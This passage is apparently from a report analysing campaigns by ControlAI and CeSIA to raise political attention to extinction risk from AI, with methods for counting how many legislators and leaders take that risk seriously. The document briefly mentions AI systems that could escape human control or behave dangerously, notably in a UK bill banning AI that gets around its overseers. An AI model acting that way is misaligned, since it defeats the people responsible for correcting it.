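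Newer evidence makes it less clear which message to use. A policy advocate replying to the CeSIA essay described an experiment by the research group Social Change Lab with about 3,500 people. People raised job loss first, but it was among the harms least effective at getting them to act. Extinction resonated least of the eleven harms, yet reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. People may need to see how a catastrophe could happen before they worry about it.

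### Everyone in the democratic process

ControlAI, founded in 2023, wants an international ban on the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps:

1. Design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, such as a licensing system and a ban on AI that automates AI research.
2. Inform "every relevant person in the democratic process", from legislators and civil servants to journalists and civil society groups, and convince them to take a stance on those policies.

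ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* criticises other plans for working "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically". The group's own approach has to be open about beliefs and able to grow by adding ordinary staff, so that it does not depend on a few gifted, well-connected people.

The funding appeal, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, explains why ControlAI wants such a wide audience. Presidents, ministers and their officials negotiate treaties, but they rarely take a bold position alone. They respond to colleagues, advisers, family, the news, legislators and voters. A ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, so they would need to feel pressure from many directions. If only one small faction asks for a ban, others will ignore the faction or push it out. This argument directly challenges the idea of persuading a thousand insiders.

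ControlAI disagrees just as firmly with campaigns about everyday harms. It argues that people who vaguely dislike AI will settle for half-measures, and that only people who understand the danger of extinction will insist on a ban. The group cites environmentalism as a warning because the movement is hugely prominent, yet many of its members oppose nuclear power, which would reduce emissions. ControlAI's staff do not campaign on job loss, and they count a legislator's speech as a success only if it deals with extinction or superintelligence.

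*The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the plan. Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, believes that most voters and policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. In his view, policy groups act as though the difficulty were persuasion, and so they worry too much about looking respectable. CeSIA's head sees a similar problem but would try to reach far fewer people.

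In Britain, ControlAI asked MPs and peers to sign a public statement before it pressed them on a ban. García Martínez, who leads this work, says the group is betting that a problem has to become common knowledge before anyone can address it. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Private briefings can persuade a hundred MPs and still leave each of them believing that they are alone. When their names appear on a public statement, they can see that others agree.

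The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small difference between two groups can greatly change the outcome of this kind of process. Suppose each of 100 MPs will sign once a certain number of colleagues have signed, with a different number for each MP, from 0 to 99. The MP who needs no colleagues signs first, the MP who needs one follows, and eventually all 100 sign. If the second MP instead needs two colleagues, only the first MP signs, although the two groups are almost identical. The first few supporters are therefore worth a lot of effort, but success in one parliament is weak evidence that a campaign will succeed in another.

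García Martínez describes a similar pattern in Westminster. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which existing supporters began introducing their colleagues. More constituents were also writing to their MPs through ControlAI's website, so pressure from voters and the example of colleagues reinforced each other. She says deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress also helped, which makes it hard to tell how much of the acceleration came from common knowledge.

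With $50 million a year, ControlAI would employ about 18 people to brief Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months. It would spend $16 million on advertising and try to expand its list of supporters from 180,000 to two million. About 2% of the people on its list respond when the group asks them to contact a legislator. At that rate, a list of two million would produce 40,000 messages per request, or about 75 for each member of Congress if all the supporters were American and spread evenly. Seventy-five messages are unlikely to impress a busy office, but the group plans to concentrate on selected states. ControlAI says the 10% chance of success in the title of its funding appeal is mostly gut feeling.

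Critics fear that politicians who learn how powerful AI could become will want it for themselves. One commenter on the appeal points to Elon Musk, whose alarm about AI led him to help found OpenAI, and expects governments to react with an arms race. ControlAI replies that people in AI companies did what their careers had prepared them to do, whereas democracies share decisions among many people, which should favour caution once those people understand the danger. This reply raises a problem for ControlAI, because if shared decision-making makes it hard to start a race, it also makes it hard to pass a ban, which needs the agreement of every veto player. Democracies have also joined arms races before, and another commenter notes that political decisions led to the creation of atomic weapons as well as helping to limit them.

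The same commenter warns that politicians may reassure campaigners and then act as if the conversation never happened. ControlAI's statement leaves some room for this because an MP can sign it without supporting a ban. It mentions the risk of extinction but calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". After a parliamentarian interrupted one of her briefings to say that it was possible to go home "very aware and still not know what to do", García Martínez now brings up practical next steps earlier in the conversation. In the report on its 2025 work, ControlAI also promises to move faster from awareness to policy.

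### The facts in dispute

Much of this argument is about whether leaders follow voters or experts. CeSIA's head expects advisers to have the most influence, Trippenbach and colleagues expect politicians to respond to salience, and ControlAI thinks officials need to hear from both voters and experts. The alarm in Congress in September 2026 is slight evidence that leaders follow experts, because it began with a warning from company insiders. But the warning was public, and some of the legislators who reacted may have been thinking about how their voters would see it. Cases where experts and voters disagreed would be more informative, as would cases where a leader acted long before salience rose.

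The campaigners also disagree about whether public pressure produces measures against catastrophic risk or against other harms. ControlAI's fear of half-measures is reasonable, but private meetings have the same problem. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments with its ability to hack computer systems. CeSIA's head found that this helped in meetings with ministers' offices, but that officials would not go beyond cyberattacks. At the G7, a group of seven large democracies, child safety was the leading AI concern that year, and the ministers' declaration left out loss of control. Voters' worries may partly explain this. To separate the effects of public pressure from those of private meetings, a researcher would need to compare laws made under heavy public attention with laws made quietly, and check which of them mention loss of control.

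The least examined of these disputes is how long elite support lasts. Suppose a fifth of the thousand people in CeSIA's target group change jobs each year. After three years only 512 of the original thousand would remain (0.8³ = 0.512), and campaigners would have to persuade about 200 newcomers a year to keep the same number persuaded. CeSIA's head recommends explaining the risk itself, because officials who adopt a recommendation without understanding the reasons cannot defend it when it becomes inconvenient. That helps while the official remains, but a successor inherits the recommendation without having heard the explanation.

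Public support does not disappear in a ministerial reshuffle, but it can fade for other reasons. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) raises the question of whether intermittent political pressure lasts long enough to shape effective safeguards. ControlAI's answer is to spread awareness so widely that no single departure matters, but this would fail if a change of government brought in a party that had come to see AI safety as its opponents' cause. A useful test would compare how well policies with a public following and policies that only officials cared about survive a change of minister or government.

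## Counting what leaders and legislators say

To find out whether leaders follow voters or experts, a researcher first needs to know what leaders paid attention to and when. Their public statements are the easiest evidence to collect because they are dated and go back decades. But politicians choose what to say in public, and a speech or post may reveal little about how they spend their time.

### Coding a leader's speech

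Political scientists often measure a government's priorities from the speeches it prepares most carefully. The Comparative Agendas Project, an international network of researchers, covers the US president's State of the Union address and the King's Speech, which the British government writes and the monarch reads out to open a session of Parliament. The usual method has four steps:

1. Split the speech into "quasi-sentences", each with a single policy idea. A sentence with two ideas becomes two quasi-sentences.
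2. Give each quasi-sentence one code from a shared list of about 20 major topics, such as health or defence, and more than 200 subtopics.
3. Have two people code the speech separately, compare their work and settle disagreements.
4. Divide the number of quasi-sentences on a topic by the total. The result is that topic's share of the speech.

Joe Biden's State of the Union address of 7 March 2024 shows why coding speeches by topic is too coarse for catastrophic AI risk. Biden asked Congress to "harness the promise of AI and protect us from its peril", and then to ban AI voice impersonation. The first request counts twice because it contains two ideas. Coders would probably put both requests under technology, and the score would be the same whether the peril was a scam phone call or human extinction. A researcher studying catastrophic risk needs extra codes for whether the speaker mentioned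 mass death or loss of control, and whether they endorsed, doubted or dismissed the idea.

A leader or minister from nearly every country also speaks each September in the UN General Debate. The political scientists Alexander Baturo, Niheer Dasandi and Slava Mikhaylov collected the texts, and later versions of their collection go back to 1946. It contains more than 10,000 speeches, so researchers mostly analyse it by computer. A search for "artificial intelligence" takes seconds, but it returns passages about drone warfare and economic development along with any about catastrophe. Some countries send a foreign minister, whose words are weaker evidence of what the head of government thinks.

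Mentioning AI in one of these speeches takes more effort and carries more political risk than mentioning it in a post online. The monarch takes ten to fifteen minutes to read out a programme for the whole session, and ministries compete for a line in it. A sentence on AI takes the place of something else, many officials have to approve it, and opponents can later quote it as a broken promise. A junior aide can write a post in a morning without leaving anything else out.

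Governments may not act even on what they say in a major speech. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the British government said it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models, but a year later it had not introduced a bill. This fits Walgrave and Van Aelst's finding that outside pressure affects speeches much more readily than it affects laws.

### What leaders have said since 2023

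| Date | Speaker and occasion | What the speaker said about AI | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2023 | Ursula von der Leyen, address to the European Parliament | Quoted experts who wanted the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority | Catastrophe |
| 19 September 2023 | Joe Biden, UN General Debate | Wanted AI to be safe before release, and people to govern AI and not the reverse | Safety in general |
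| 26 October 2023 | Rishi Sunak, speech in London | Said AI could help people build biological weapons and that humanity could lose control of superintelligence | Catastrophe |
| 24 September 2024 | Joe Biden, UN General Debate | Listed new pathogens and bioweapons among AI's risks, beside deepfakes and disinformation | Misuse, partly catastrophic |
| 23 September 2025 | Donald Trump, UN General Debate | Proposed using AI to verify the ban on biological weapons, and said in passing that AI could be dangerous | Security |
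| 24 September 2025 | Volodymyr Zelensky, UN General Debate | Called rules for AI weapons as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons | Military |
| 20 January 2026 | Mark Carney, speech in Davos | Wanted democracies to avoid depending on superpowers and giant technology companies | Economic |
| 24 February 2026 | Donald Trump, State of the Union | Discussed the cost of electricity for data centres | Economic |

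The clearest warnings came within about six weeks in the autumn of 2023, just before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Even then, Sunak described losing control of AI as an unlikely, extreme case and told people not to lose sleep over it. Later speeches were more often about weapons, investment and electricity.

Part of this change came from elections that replaced Sunak and Biden with leaders who had other priorities. But von der Leyen kept her post, and in her September 2025 address she talked about investing in large European computing centres for AI. These are prominent examples rather than a representative sample, so they cannot show how often leaders mention catastrophe. A proper study would code every major address in the period, including the many that never mention AI.

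### Four counts of Congress

Legislators make far more statements than presidents do, and several people have tried to count how many members of the US Congress take advanced AI seriously. In January 2026, Zephaniah Roe published one such count, which cost about $300 to produce. Roe used Anthropic's Claude to search the web for every member's statements on AI, then used an OpenAI model to score each member on three scales: how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

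Roe counted roughly 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, or 28%. Roe checked many of the quotes and found few errors, but warned that the scores were noisy.

A legislator can take AGI seriously without fearing it. Roe named 21 members and described seven of them as worried only or mainly about losing a race with China. One of the seven was Brett Guthrie, then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which writes much of the country's technology law. Some entries also rest on very little evidence, such as Dan Crenshaw's, which was based on a 2023 podcast.

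In mid-2026, CeSIA's head cited a figure of 40 members of Congress from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, a Washington advocacy group. The tracker counts current members who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, so it can include members who aren't worried about either. It is a running total, so it doesn't fall when a member loses interest. CeSIA's head also wrote that the number had grown from a handful in early 2023 and was doubling about every 5.5 months. These figures are inconsistent. If a handful means five, growing to 40 over about 40 months means doubling about every 13 months. Doubling every 5.5 months from the start would have produced more than 700 members, but Congress has only 535. The faster rate may describe a recent spurt.

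In 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news site, collected statements and bills from 256 members of Congress and sorted the members as critical of AI, positive about it or mixed. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive, while fewer than 15% of each party held the opposite view. (Mathur's party totals, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, add up to 255.) This is good evidence of a partisan split over AI in general but weak evidence of what members think about catastrophic risk, because a member could count as critical for defending state AI laws or complaining about surveillance.

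Mathur also emailed every member to ask whether their label was right, and 48 gave interviews or sent statements. Anxious Democratic press officers called to say that "critical" was too simple, and Mathur moved a dozen Democrats to "mixed". Without those changes, about 69% of Democrats would have been labeled "critical". Only one Democrat's office objected to the label "positive".

The newest count is also the one closest to catastrophic risk. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) gives letter grades to members of the Congress that meets in January 2027. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or long-term future.) Forty-two senators and 120 representatives received an A or B, which means they have made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Claude did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked nearly every senator but fewer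 of the representatives, so the House figure is less reliable.

### Why the counts do not show a trend

| Count | Members covered | What the count looked for | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe, January 2026 | The outgoing Congress | Takes AGI seriously | Two AI models, with spot checks | About 20 |
| AI Policy Network, mid-2026 | The outgoing Congress | Has publicly discussed AGI or loss of control | An advocacy group | 40 |
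| NOTUS, 2026 | 256 members of the outgoing Congress | General attitude to AI | A journalist, with replies from 48 members | Most Democrats critical, most Republicans positive |
| Amram, November 2026 | The incoming Congress | Has made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously | Claude, then a person for most senators | 162 |

The three counts, 20, 40 and 162, increase eightfold over ten months. Attention probably rose, since Amram counted after the warnings of September 2026, but some of the difference must come from the definitions. For example, a senator who said that AI could help terrorists create a pandemic, but never mentioned AGI, might be missing from the first two counts and still get a B from Amram. A representative who wanted the United States to build AGI before China could be in the first two counts and get a poor grade from Amram.

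The group of members also changed, because Amram graded newly elected members and left out those who had lost or retired. A better search model may also find, in November, a speech that an older one missed in January, and the member would then seem to have become concerned in between.

To measure a trend, a researcher could use the same rubric and model throughout, hide the dates of the statements, and grade each member's record as it stood every six months. Following only the members who served for the whole period would keep turnover from being mistaken for changes of mind. A similar project, DConAI, already charts support over time, though Amram believes humans have checked less of its grading.

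### One count read three ways

Amram's figures come to 162 of the 535 members of Congress (30%), including 42% of senators and 28% of House members.

Office weighting uses Shapley and Shubik's ratio of 2 : 9 : 350 for a representative, a senator and the president. President Trump has dismissed the danger, so he adds nothing to the concerned side:

concerned: (120 × 2) + (42 × 9) + (0 × 350) = 618

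total: (435 × 2) + (100 × 9) + (1 × 350) = 2,120

share: 618 ÷ 2,120 = 29%

This is almost the same as the headcount only by coincidence. Senators count for more and are more often concerned, which raises the share within Congress to 35%, but the president's dismissal lowers the total again. If the president became concerned, the total would rise to 46%, and he alone would add more than all 120 representatives together. On the Banzhaf index, where the president counts for much less, the share is 31% if he is dismissive and 35% if he is concerned.

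A group's percentage of voting power still does not show whether it can pass or stop a bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 42 concerned senators could block one that cancelled state AI laws if they all voted together, but they would be 18 votes short of advancing one that required safety tests. Some budget bills need only a simple majority, so the 42 could not block those on their own. In June 2025, Republicans tried to use such a bill to stop states from regulating AI, as Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes. In the House, the 120 representatives would need 98 more votes for a majority.

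Neither calculation accounts for agenda control, which depends on who will hold the posts that decide what comes up. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take over on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

Senate Democrats have chosen Chuck Schumer as majority leader. *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) reports that twelve of them voted for Chris Van Hollen instead. Amram calls Van Hollen "a strong 'A'" and Schumer "only a B". Each man counts once in a headcount and nine times on the power index regardless of who won, although the winner will control the Senate's schedule.

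House Democrats nominated Hakeem Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11. He still needs a majority of the whole House in January (Rosenberg, 2026, *Jeffries Poised to Make History as Democrats Nominate Him for Speaker*).

Who will chair the committees is less certain. The majority party picks the chairs, and seniority usually matters most, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a client guide from the law firm Jenner & Block. For committees, the table lists senior Democrats in the outgoing Congress, who may yet take other posts.

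| Post | Likely holder | Public record on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Senate majority leader | Chuck Schumer | Amram's B for taking catastrophic risk seriously |
| Speaker of the House | Hakeem Jeffries | Promised in November 2026 to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department |
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell | Co-wrote a 2024 bill to give the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law |
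| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone | Best known for work on data privacy |
| Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations | Richard Blumenthal | Co-wrote the bill to test advanced AI systems |
| Senate Armed Services | Jack Reed | Sponsored a 2024 bill on extreme AI risks |
| Senate Banking | Elizabeth Warren | Pressed Nvidia in November 2026 over export controls |

Schumer, Blumenthal and Reed have clear records on extreme risk. Cantwell's bill dealt with testing and standards more generally. The statements from Jeffries and Warren were about corruption and chips for China, so they are poor evidence of whether either is concerned about catastrophe.

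Blumenthal is likely to chair this subcommittee, and Jenner & Block note that its chair can issue subpoenas alone. Most Senate committees need the senior Republican's agreement or a vote. As chair, Blumenthal could force AI companies to hand over documents about dangerous behaviour in their systems.

A campaigner would target different people depending on which of the three readings they used. Using the headcount, they would try to win over more members, in whichever office is easiest to enter, while using the power index, they would focus on the president. Using the list of posts, they would work on Jeffries and the next chair of House Energy and Commerce, because a Senate bill would need their help to get through the House. This list could change soon, because one senator has proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI*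 (2026). The chair of that committee would immediately belong near the top.

A short list is sensitive to individual mistakes. If a grader is wrong about one politician in ten, a list of seven has a 52% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.9⁷). But such a list is easy to check, since one person can read everything that seven politicians have said about AI.

### Errors in scoring

Mistakes do not cancel out in a headcount either. Suppose a grader wrongly counts one in ten unconcerned members as concerned and misses one in ten concerned members. If 136 members were truly concerned, the grader would count 122 of them and 40 of the other 399, for a total of 162. Amram's figure could then be too high by 26 people, simply because there are more unconcerned members to misclassify. The problem is worse for rare views. If Roe's models had wrongly counted just 2% of the members who did not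 take AGI seriously, those errors would make up half of the 20.

Thin evidence also tends to produce extreme scores. OpenPolicyAI's *All Politicians*, an anonymous website, rates senators on "AI governance alignment". It gives John Thune, the outgoing Republican majority leader, 100% with 60% confidence. Ron Wyden, a Democrat and frequent critic of technology companies, gets 87% with 77% confidence. A senator with only two quotes on record can easily score 100% if both are friendly, while one with fifty quotes has usually said something that lowers the average. Ranking members by score alone may therefore put those with the least evidence near the top.

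### Cheap talk and private interest

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Much of what the counts of Congress rely on is cheap talk, including posts on X. Sponsoring a bill, by contrast, takes staff time and gives opponents something to attack. The bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, introduced in September 2025, had a single co-sponsor that November, as AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* records. An earlier bill on extreme AI risks had five sponsors from both parties, including Reed and the Republican Mitt Romney, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

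The single co-sponsor and Amram's 42 senators were counted a year apart, so some of the gap may be real growth in concern. Members also decline to co-sponsor bills for many reasons, such as disliking the details or waiting for a rival version. Still, a senator who says that AI could end humanity but will not sponsor any legislation about it is probably near the bottom of CeSIA's ladder. During the alarm of September 2026, Gold and Wu (2026) found in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that members issuing warnings had not agreed on what to do.

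Silence can be just as misleading. Thune seemed in no hurry to schedule AI legislation that month, but people with knowledge of the talks said he was negotiating an AI safety bill with Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chair, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Leaders have good reason to say little during negotiations. Thune will lose control of the schedule in January, though he will keep whatever interest he has in AI legislation.

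Nancy Pelosi is an even clearer case. In 2023, just after stepping down as the House Democrats' leader, she said in a private conversation that AI was the most important issue Congress would face, according to Representative Seth Magaziner, who described the remark to NOTUS three years later. A count made in 2023 could have missed her. Her meaning would also have been hard to determine, since the remark does not mention catastrophe.

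Schumer's B may likewise understate his attention, because Amram graded what senators said, and a leader can spend many hours on a subject while speaking about it cautiously. When he was majority leader, Schumer held closed briefings on AI for all senators, and in December 2023 he invited experts to a forum on "doomsday scenarios", to which Omaar (2023) submitted *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*.

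Counting members' statements may change what they say. The offices that objected to Mathur's label were managing their members' image, which they could do without any member changing a vote. If donors or campaigners start to reward an A from Amram, some members will learn what to say to get one. Statements made before anyone was grading are therefore safer evidence.

### Statements about China

American politicians often discuss advanced AI and China together, so a keyword search has trouble distinguishing fear of losing control of AI from fear of losing a race to China. "Existential threat" can refer to either. At a June 2025 hearing of the House committee on China, Transformer found serious interest in safety, though most of the discussion was about beating China. Raja Krishnamoorthi said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe. Jill Tokuda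 asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems and endanger the whole world.

A coder can separate these cases by the outcome the speaker fears. A statement is about competition if the fear is that China will get ahead, and about catastrophe if the fear is that someone, Chinese or not, will lose control of AI. By this rule, Tokuda's question counts as a statement about catastrophe and a speech about winning the AI race does not. Some statements fit both categories, and a method that allows only one code per sentence, such as the Comparative Agendas Project's, will record only one of the two.

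The coder also needs to read the whole passage that a quote comes from. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a collection of politicians' quotes on a website that warns about superintelligence, quotes Tokuda calling artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats". In Transformer's fuller version, Tokuda tells a witness, Mark Beall, that "your testimony makes clear" that this is so. Beall was from the AI Policy Network, the group that counts how many members discuss AGI. Tokuda seems to have agreed with him, but repeating an expert's view while questioning him is weaker evidence of conviction than volunteering it in a speech.

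## Records of meetings, briefings and staff expertise

Records of whom leaders meet, which briefings they attend and whom they employ are better evidence of their attention than most speeches, because time spent with one visitor is unavailable for another meeting. But governments publish these records mainly to expose lobbying, so they leave out much of what a researcher would want to know.

### What meeting registers leave out

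Every quarter, British departments publish lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Each entry names the minister and the organisation and gives a purpose, often in a few words. The European Commission publishes similar entries for its senior officials. The United States has no equivalent for Congress. American lobbyists must report their clients and the issues they work on, but not which officials they met. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working in 2024 for four companies: Amazon (126), Alphabet (90), Meta (65) and OpenAI (18). This measures how much attention the companies sought, and politicians may have given them much less.

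lgonza, who used the British registers for an assessment of ControlAI, notes that they omit meetings with backbench MPs, meetings with special advisers and informal contact. A bigger gap for anyone studying catastrophic risk is that they leave out conversations inside government. If the AI Security Institute briefed a minister every week on losing control of AI, the register would have no entry for it, because the institute is part of the minister's own department.

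Changes in disclosure rules can also look like changes in attention. Until December 2024, the Commission published meetings only for commissioners, their private offices and directors-general. It then extended the requirement to all managers, which raised the number of officials covered from 400 to around 1,500 (Soler, 2025, *Big tech, banking, energy*). *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025) counted 5,813 meetings in roughly the first four months under the new rules, against 2,183 in a similar period of the previous Commission. Someone unaware of the change might conclude that lobbying had nearly tripled. The count also treats a meeting with five trade associations as five meetings, because it is meant to show each organisation's access.

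The European Commission has stopped sorting its meetings by topic, so researchers have to search the descriptions. Kergueno found 492 meetings that mentioned digital policy, but this includes the rules for social media as well as the AI Act. It can also be hard to find out what was said. In February 2024, the EU's Ombudsman opened an inquiry into a complaint that the Commission does not always keep minutes when commissioners and directors-general meet lobbyists. The Commission has since begun to publish minutes, though Soler observes that their value will depend on how much detail officials include.

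### Who gets the meetings

lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and industry or groups that favour AI development from October 2024 to December 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 of them, or about five a week. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, more than the 28 that all non-industry groups had combined.

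The contrast between 530 meetings and one overstates the gap, because more than 50 organisations shared the 530, an average of about ten each. ControlAI was also concentrating on backbenchers and peers, as lgonza points out, so it would be expected to meet few ministers. The comparison between industry and everyone else is more useful. lgonza puts it at 8.7 to 1 in the lead department, although 28 meetings out of 314 would make it about 10 to 1. The difference may be due to meetings that were hard to classify. At either ratio, a minister who relied on these meetings for information about AI would have heard mostly from companies that sell it.

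The European figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) covers most of the year in which the EU settled the main terms of its AI Act.

| Visitors at meetings on AI, 2023 | Senior Commission officials | Members of the European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and trade associations | 84 (87%) | 185 (67%) |
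| Civil society | 12 (12%) | About 28 (10%) |
| Academics and research institutes | 1 (1%) | Among the other 64 or so (23%), with public bodies and visitors of unknown type |
| Total | 97 | 277 |

Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their private offices, nearly as many as all civil society groups had with senior Commission officials. The group published these figures in November, so they exclude the end of the year. A later article from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gives industry's share for 2023 as 78%, but it is unclear whether this is a share of officials or of meetings, so the count of 97 meetings is the better figure to use. The Parliament's total is probably too low, because for most of 2023 only committee chairs and the members handling a bill had to publish their meetings.

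Corporate Europe Observatory argues that this access weakened the law. Meetings in the Parliament peaked at 67 in March 2023, and over the following months members dropped a plan to treat all general-purpose AI as high-risk. The timing is consistent with that argument, but the plan also came out in March, and companies lobby hardest against rules that are about to affect them. The meetings may have changed members' minds, or members may already have been seeking a compromise and wanted to hear from the firms concerned. Kergueno, who also wants less corporate access, says that access does not equal legislative impact.

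A few meetings with senior officials can matter more than these totals. The German start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 high-level meetings with the German government between June and November 2023, some of them with Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economics minister, Robert Habeck. That November, Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for the models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Aleph Alpha's meetings would barely have changed a headcount of European officials who had met AI companies, although Germany's vote in the Council mattered far more to the company than most of the Parliament's 277 meetings.

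Hardly any of this shows attention to catastrophe. When Microsoft met the Commission in March 2023, it asked for rules on how people use AI rather than on the technology itself. OpenAI's lobbying meetings often included a presentation on what ChatGPT could do. A register would list these meetings under AI, along with any meeting about human extinction.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI designed its British campaign to create attention to catastrophic risk where there had been very little. Its staff meet politicians one at a time and ask them to sign the group's statement on extinction risk and regulation, as part of a plan to inform everyone in the democratic process. lgonza reports that by 5 May 2026, a team of about three people had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons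 and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The two writers disclose all this and conclude that more funding for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Outsiders can check the names of the politicians who signed, but they cannot count the ones who refused, so the 48.5% rests on ControlAI's own records.

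ControlAI's figure also applies only to politicians who agreed to a meeting. García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, and 42% were for MPs, or about 59 of the 650 members of the House of Commons. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea (2026), says the group had approached every lawmaker. The 59 were presumably more curious or more worried about AI than their colleagues. If the other 591 would sign at a rate of 10% after a briefing, the rate for the whole House would be under 14%. The figure is a good guide to how willing MPs respond to a briefing, but a poor guide to how many MPs ControlAI could eventually win over. There is also no comparison group of similar MPs who were not briefed, which is why randomised tests of lobbying are useful.

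Meetings do not seem to account for all the signatures. If 160 meetings had each been with a different politician, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures, leaving 47 unexplained. British supporters sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates led directly to between 5 and 10 signatures. Most of the rest probably came through direct requests and through colleagues who had already signed, which would fit García Martínez's account of support spreading from one parliamentarian to the next.

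On these estimates, one signature took about two briefings or between 1,000 and 2,000 emails. The emails could still be worth sending, since each took a supporter a few minutes, while briefings took up the time of a very small staff. An MP who has heard from constituents may also be more willing to accept a briefing, and the signature would then be credited to the briefing. Still, for collecting signatures, briefing politicians looks much more productive than asking voters to write to them.

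lgonza compared the campaign with eight others. The closest was Zero Hour, which asks parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill and has gained about 45 a year, while lgonza's figures put ControlAI at about 94. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months before lgonza starts the clock, which would bring ControlAI down to about 79 a year. That is still fast for a group that began with no contacts in Parliament. But backing a specific bill commits an MP to more than ControlAI's statement does, and signing a parliamentary motion, which 412 MPs did for the Big Ask climate campaign, commits them to less. The comparison shows only roughly how well ControlAI has done.

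Growth seems to have slowed, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. That works out to about eight a month in its first year, compared with about five a month from then until May. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125 at the end of July. Perhaps the most receptive politicians had already signed, or ControlAI's staff had less time to collect names once they were working on debates and draft laws.

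Few of the signatories are serving ministers. British ministers have to support government policy in public, so they can seldom sign a campaign's statement even if they agree with it. California Insider names two former ministers among the supporters, Viscount Camrose, who was responsible for AI, and Lord Browne, who was defence secretary. They know how departments work and whom to call, but they can no longer tell officials what to do. The 125 names are therefore mostly evidence of mass attention, if rank-and-file legislators are counted as part of the mass. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office, and that one meeting may have reached people with more power than dozens of the others did.

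### From signatures to a bill

Some supporters went further than signing. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which he had drafted with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. Eleven other MPs co-sponsored it. Even if all eleven had signed the statement, they and Sobel would be only about a quarter of the MPs who had, so most signatories had not yet taken this step.

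On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had written the text with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, as ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes its main provisions:

- a ban on developing AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting around the people meant to be in charge of it
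- monitoring of, and limits on, the technologies that lead to such systems
- new criminal offences, with large fines or prison sentences
- a duty on the government to seek a worldwide ban

The bill is very unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, proposed by an individual legislator rather than the government, and Parliament gives such bills very little time. About two dozen became law in 2022–23, an unusually good session for them, and nearly all of those had the government's help. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) says that members often introduce such bills simply to raise awareness. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel accepted that the bill might not lead to an international agreement but argued that it would force the government to face the threat.

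ControlAI's briefings took one MP from a signature to a detailed bill in less than two years, which shows deep attention, but they have not won the bill a place on the government's timetable. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, did more to move AI up the agenda by letting the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet, where ministers settle their priorities. However, Narayan's job covers investment and economic growth as well as safety.

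### Closed briefings for senators

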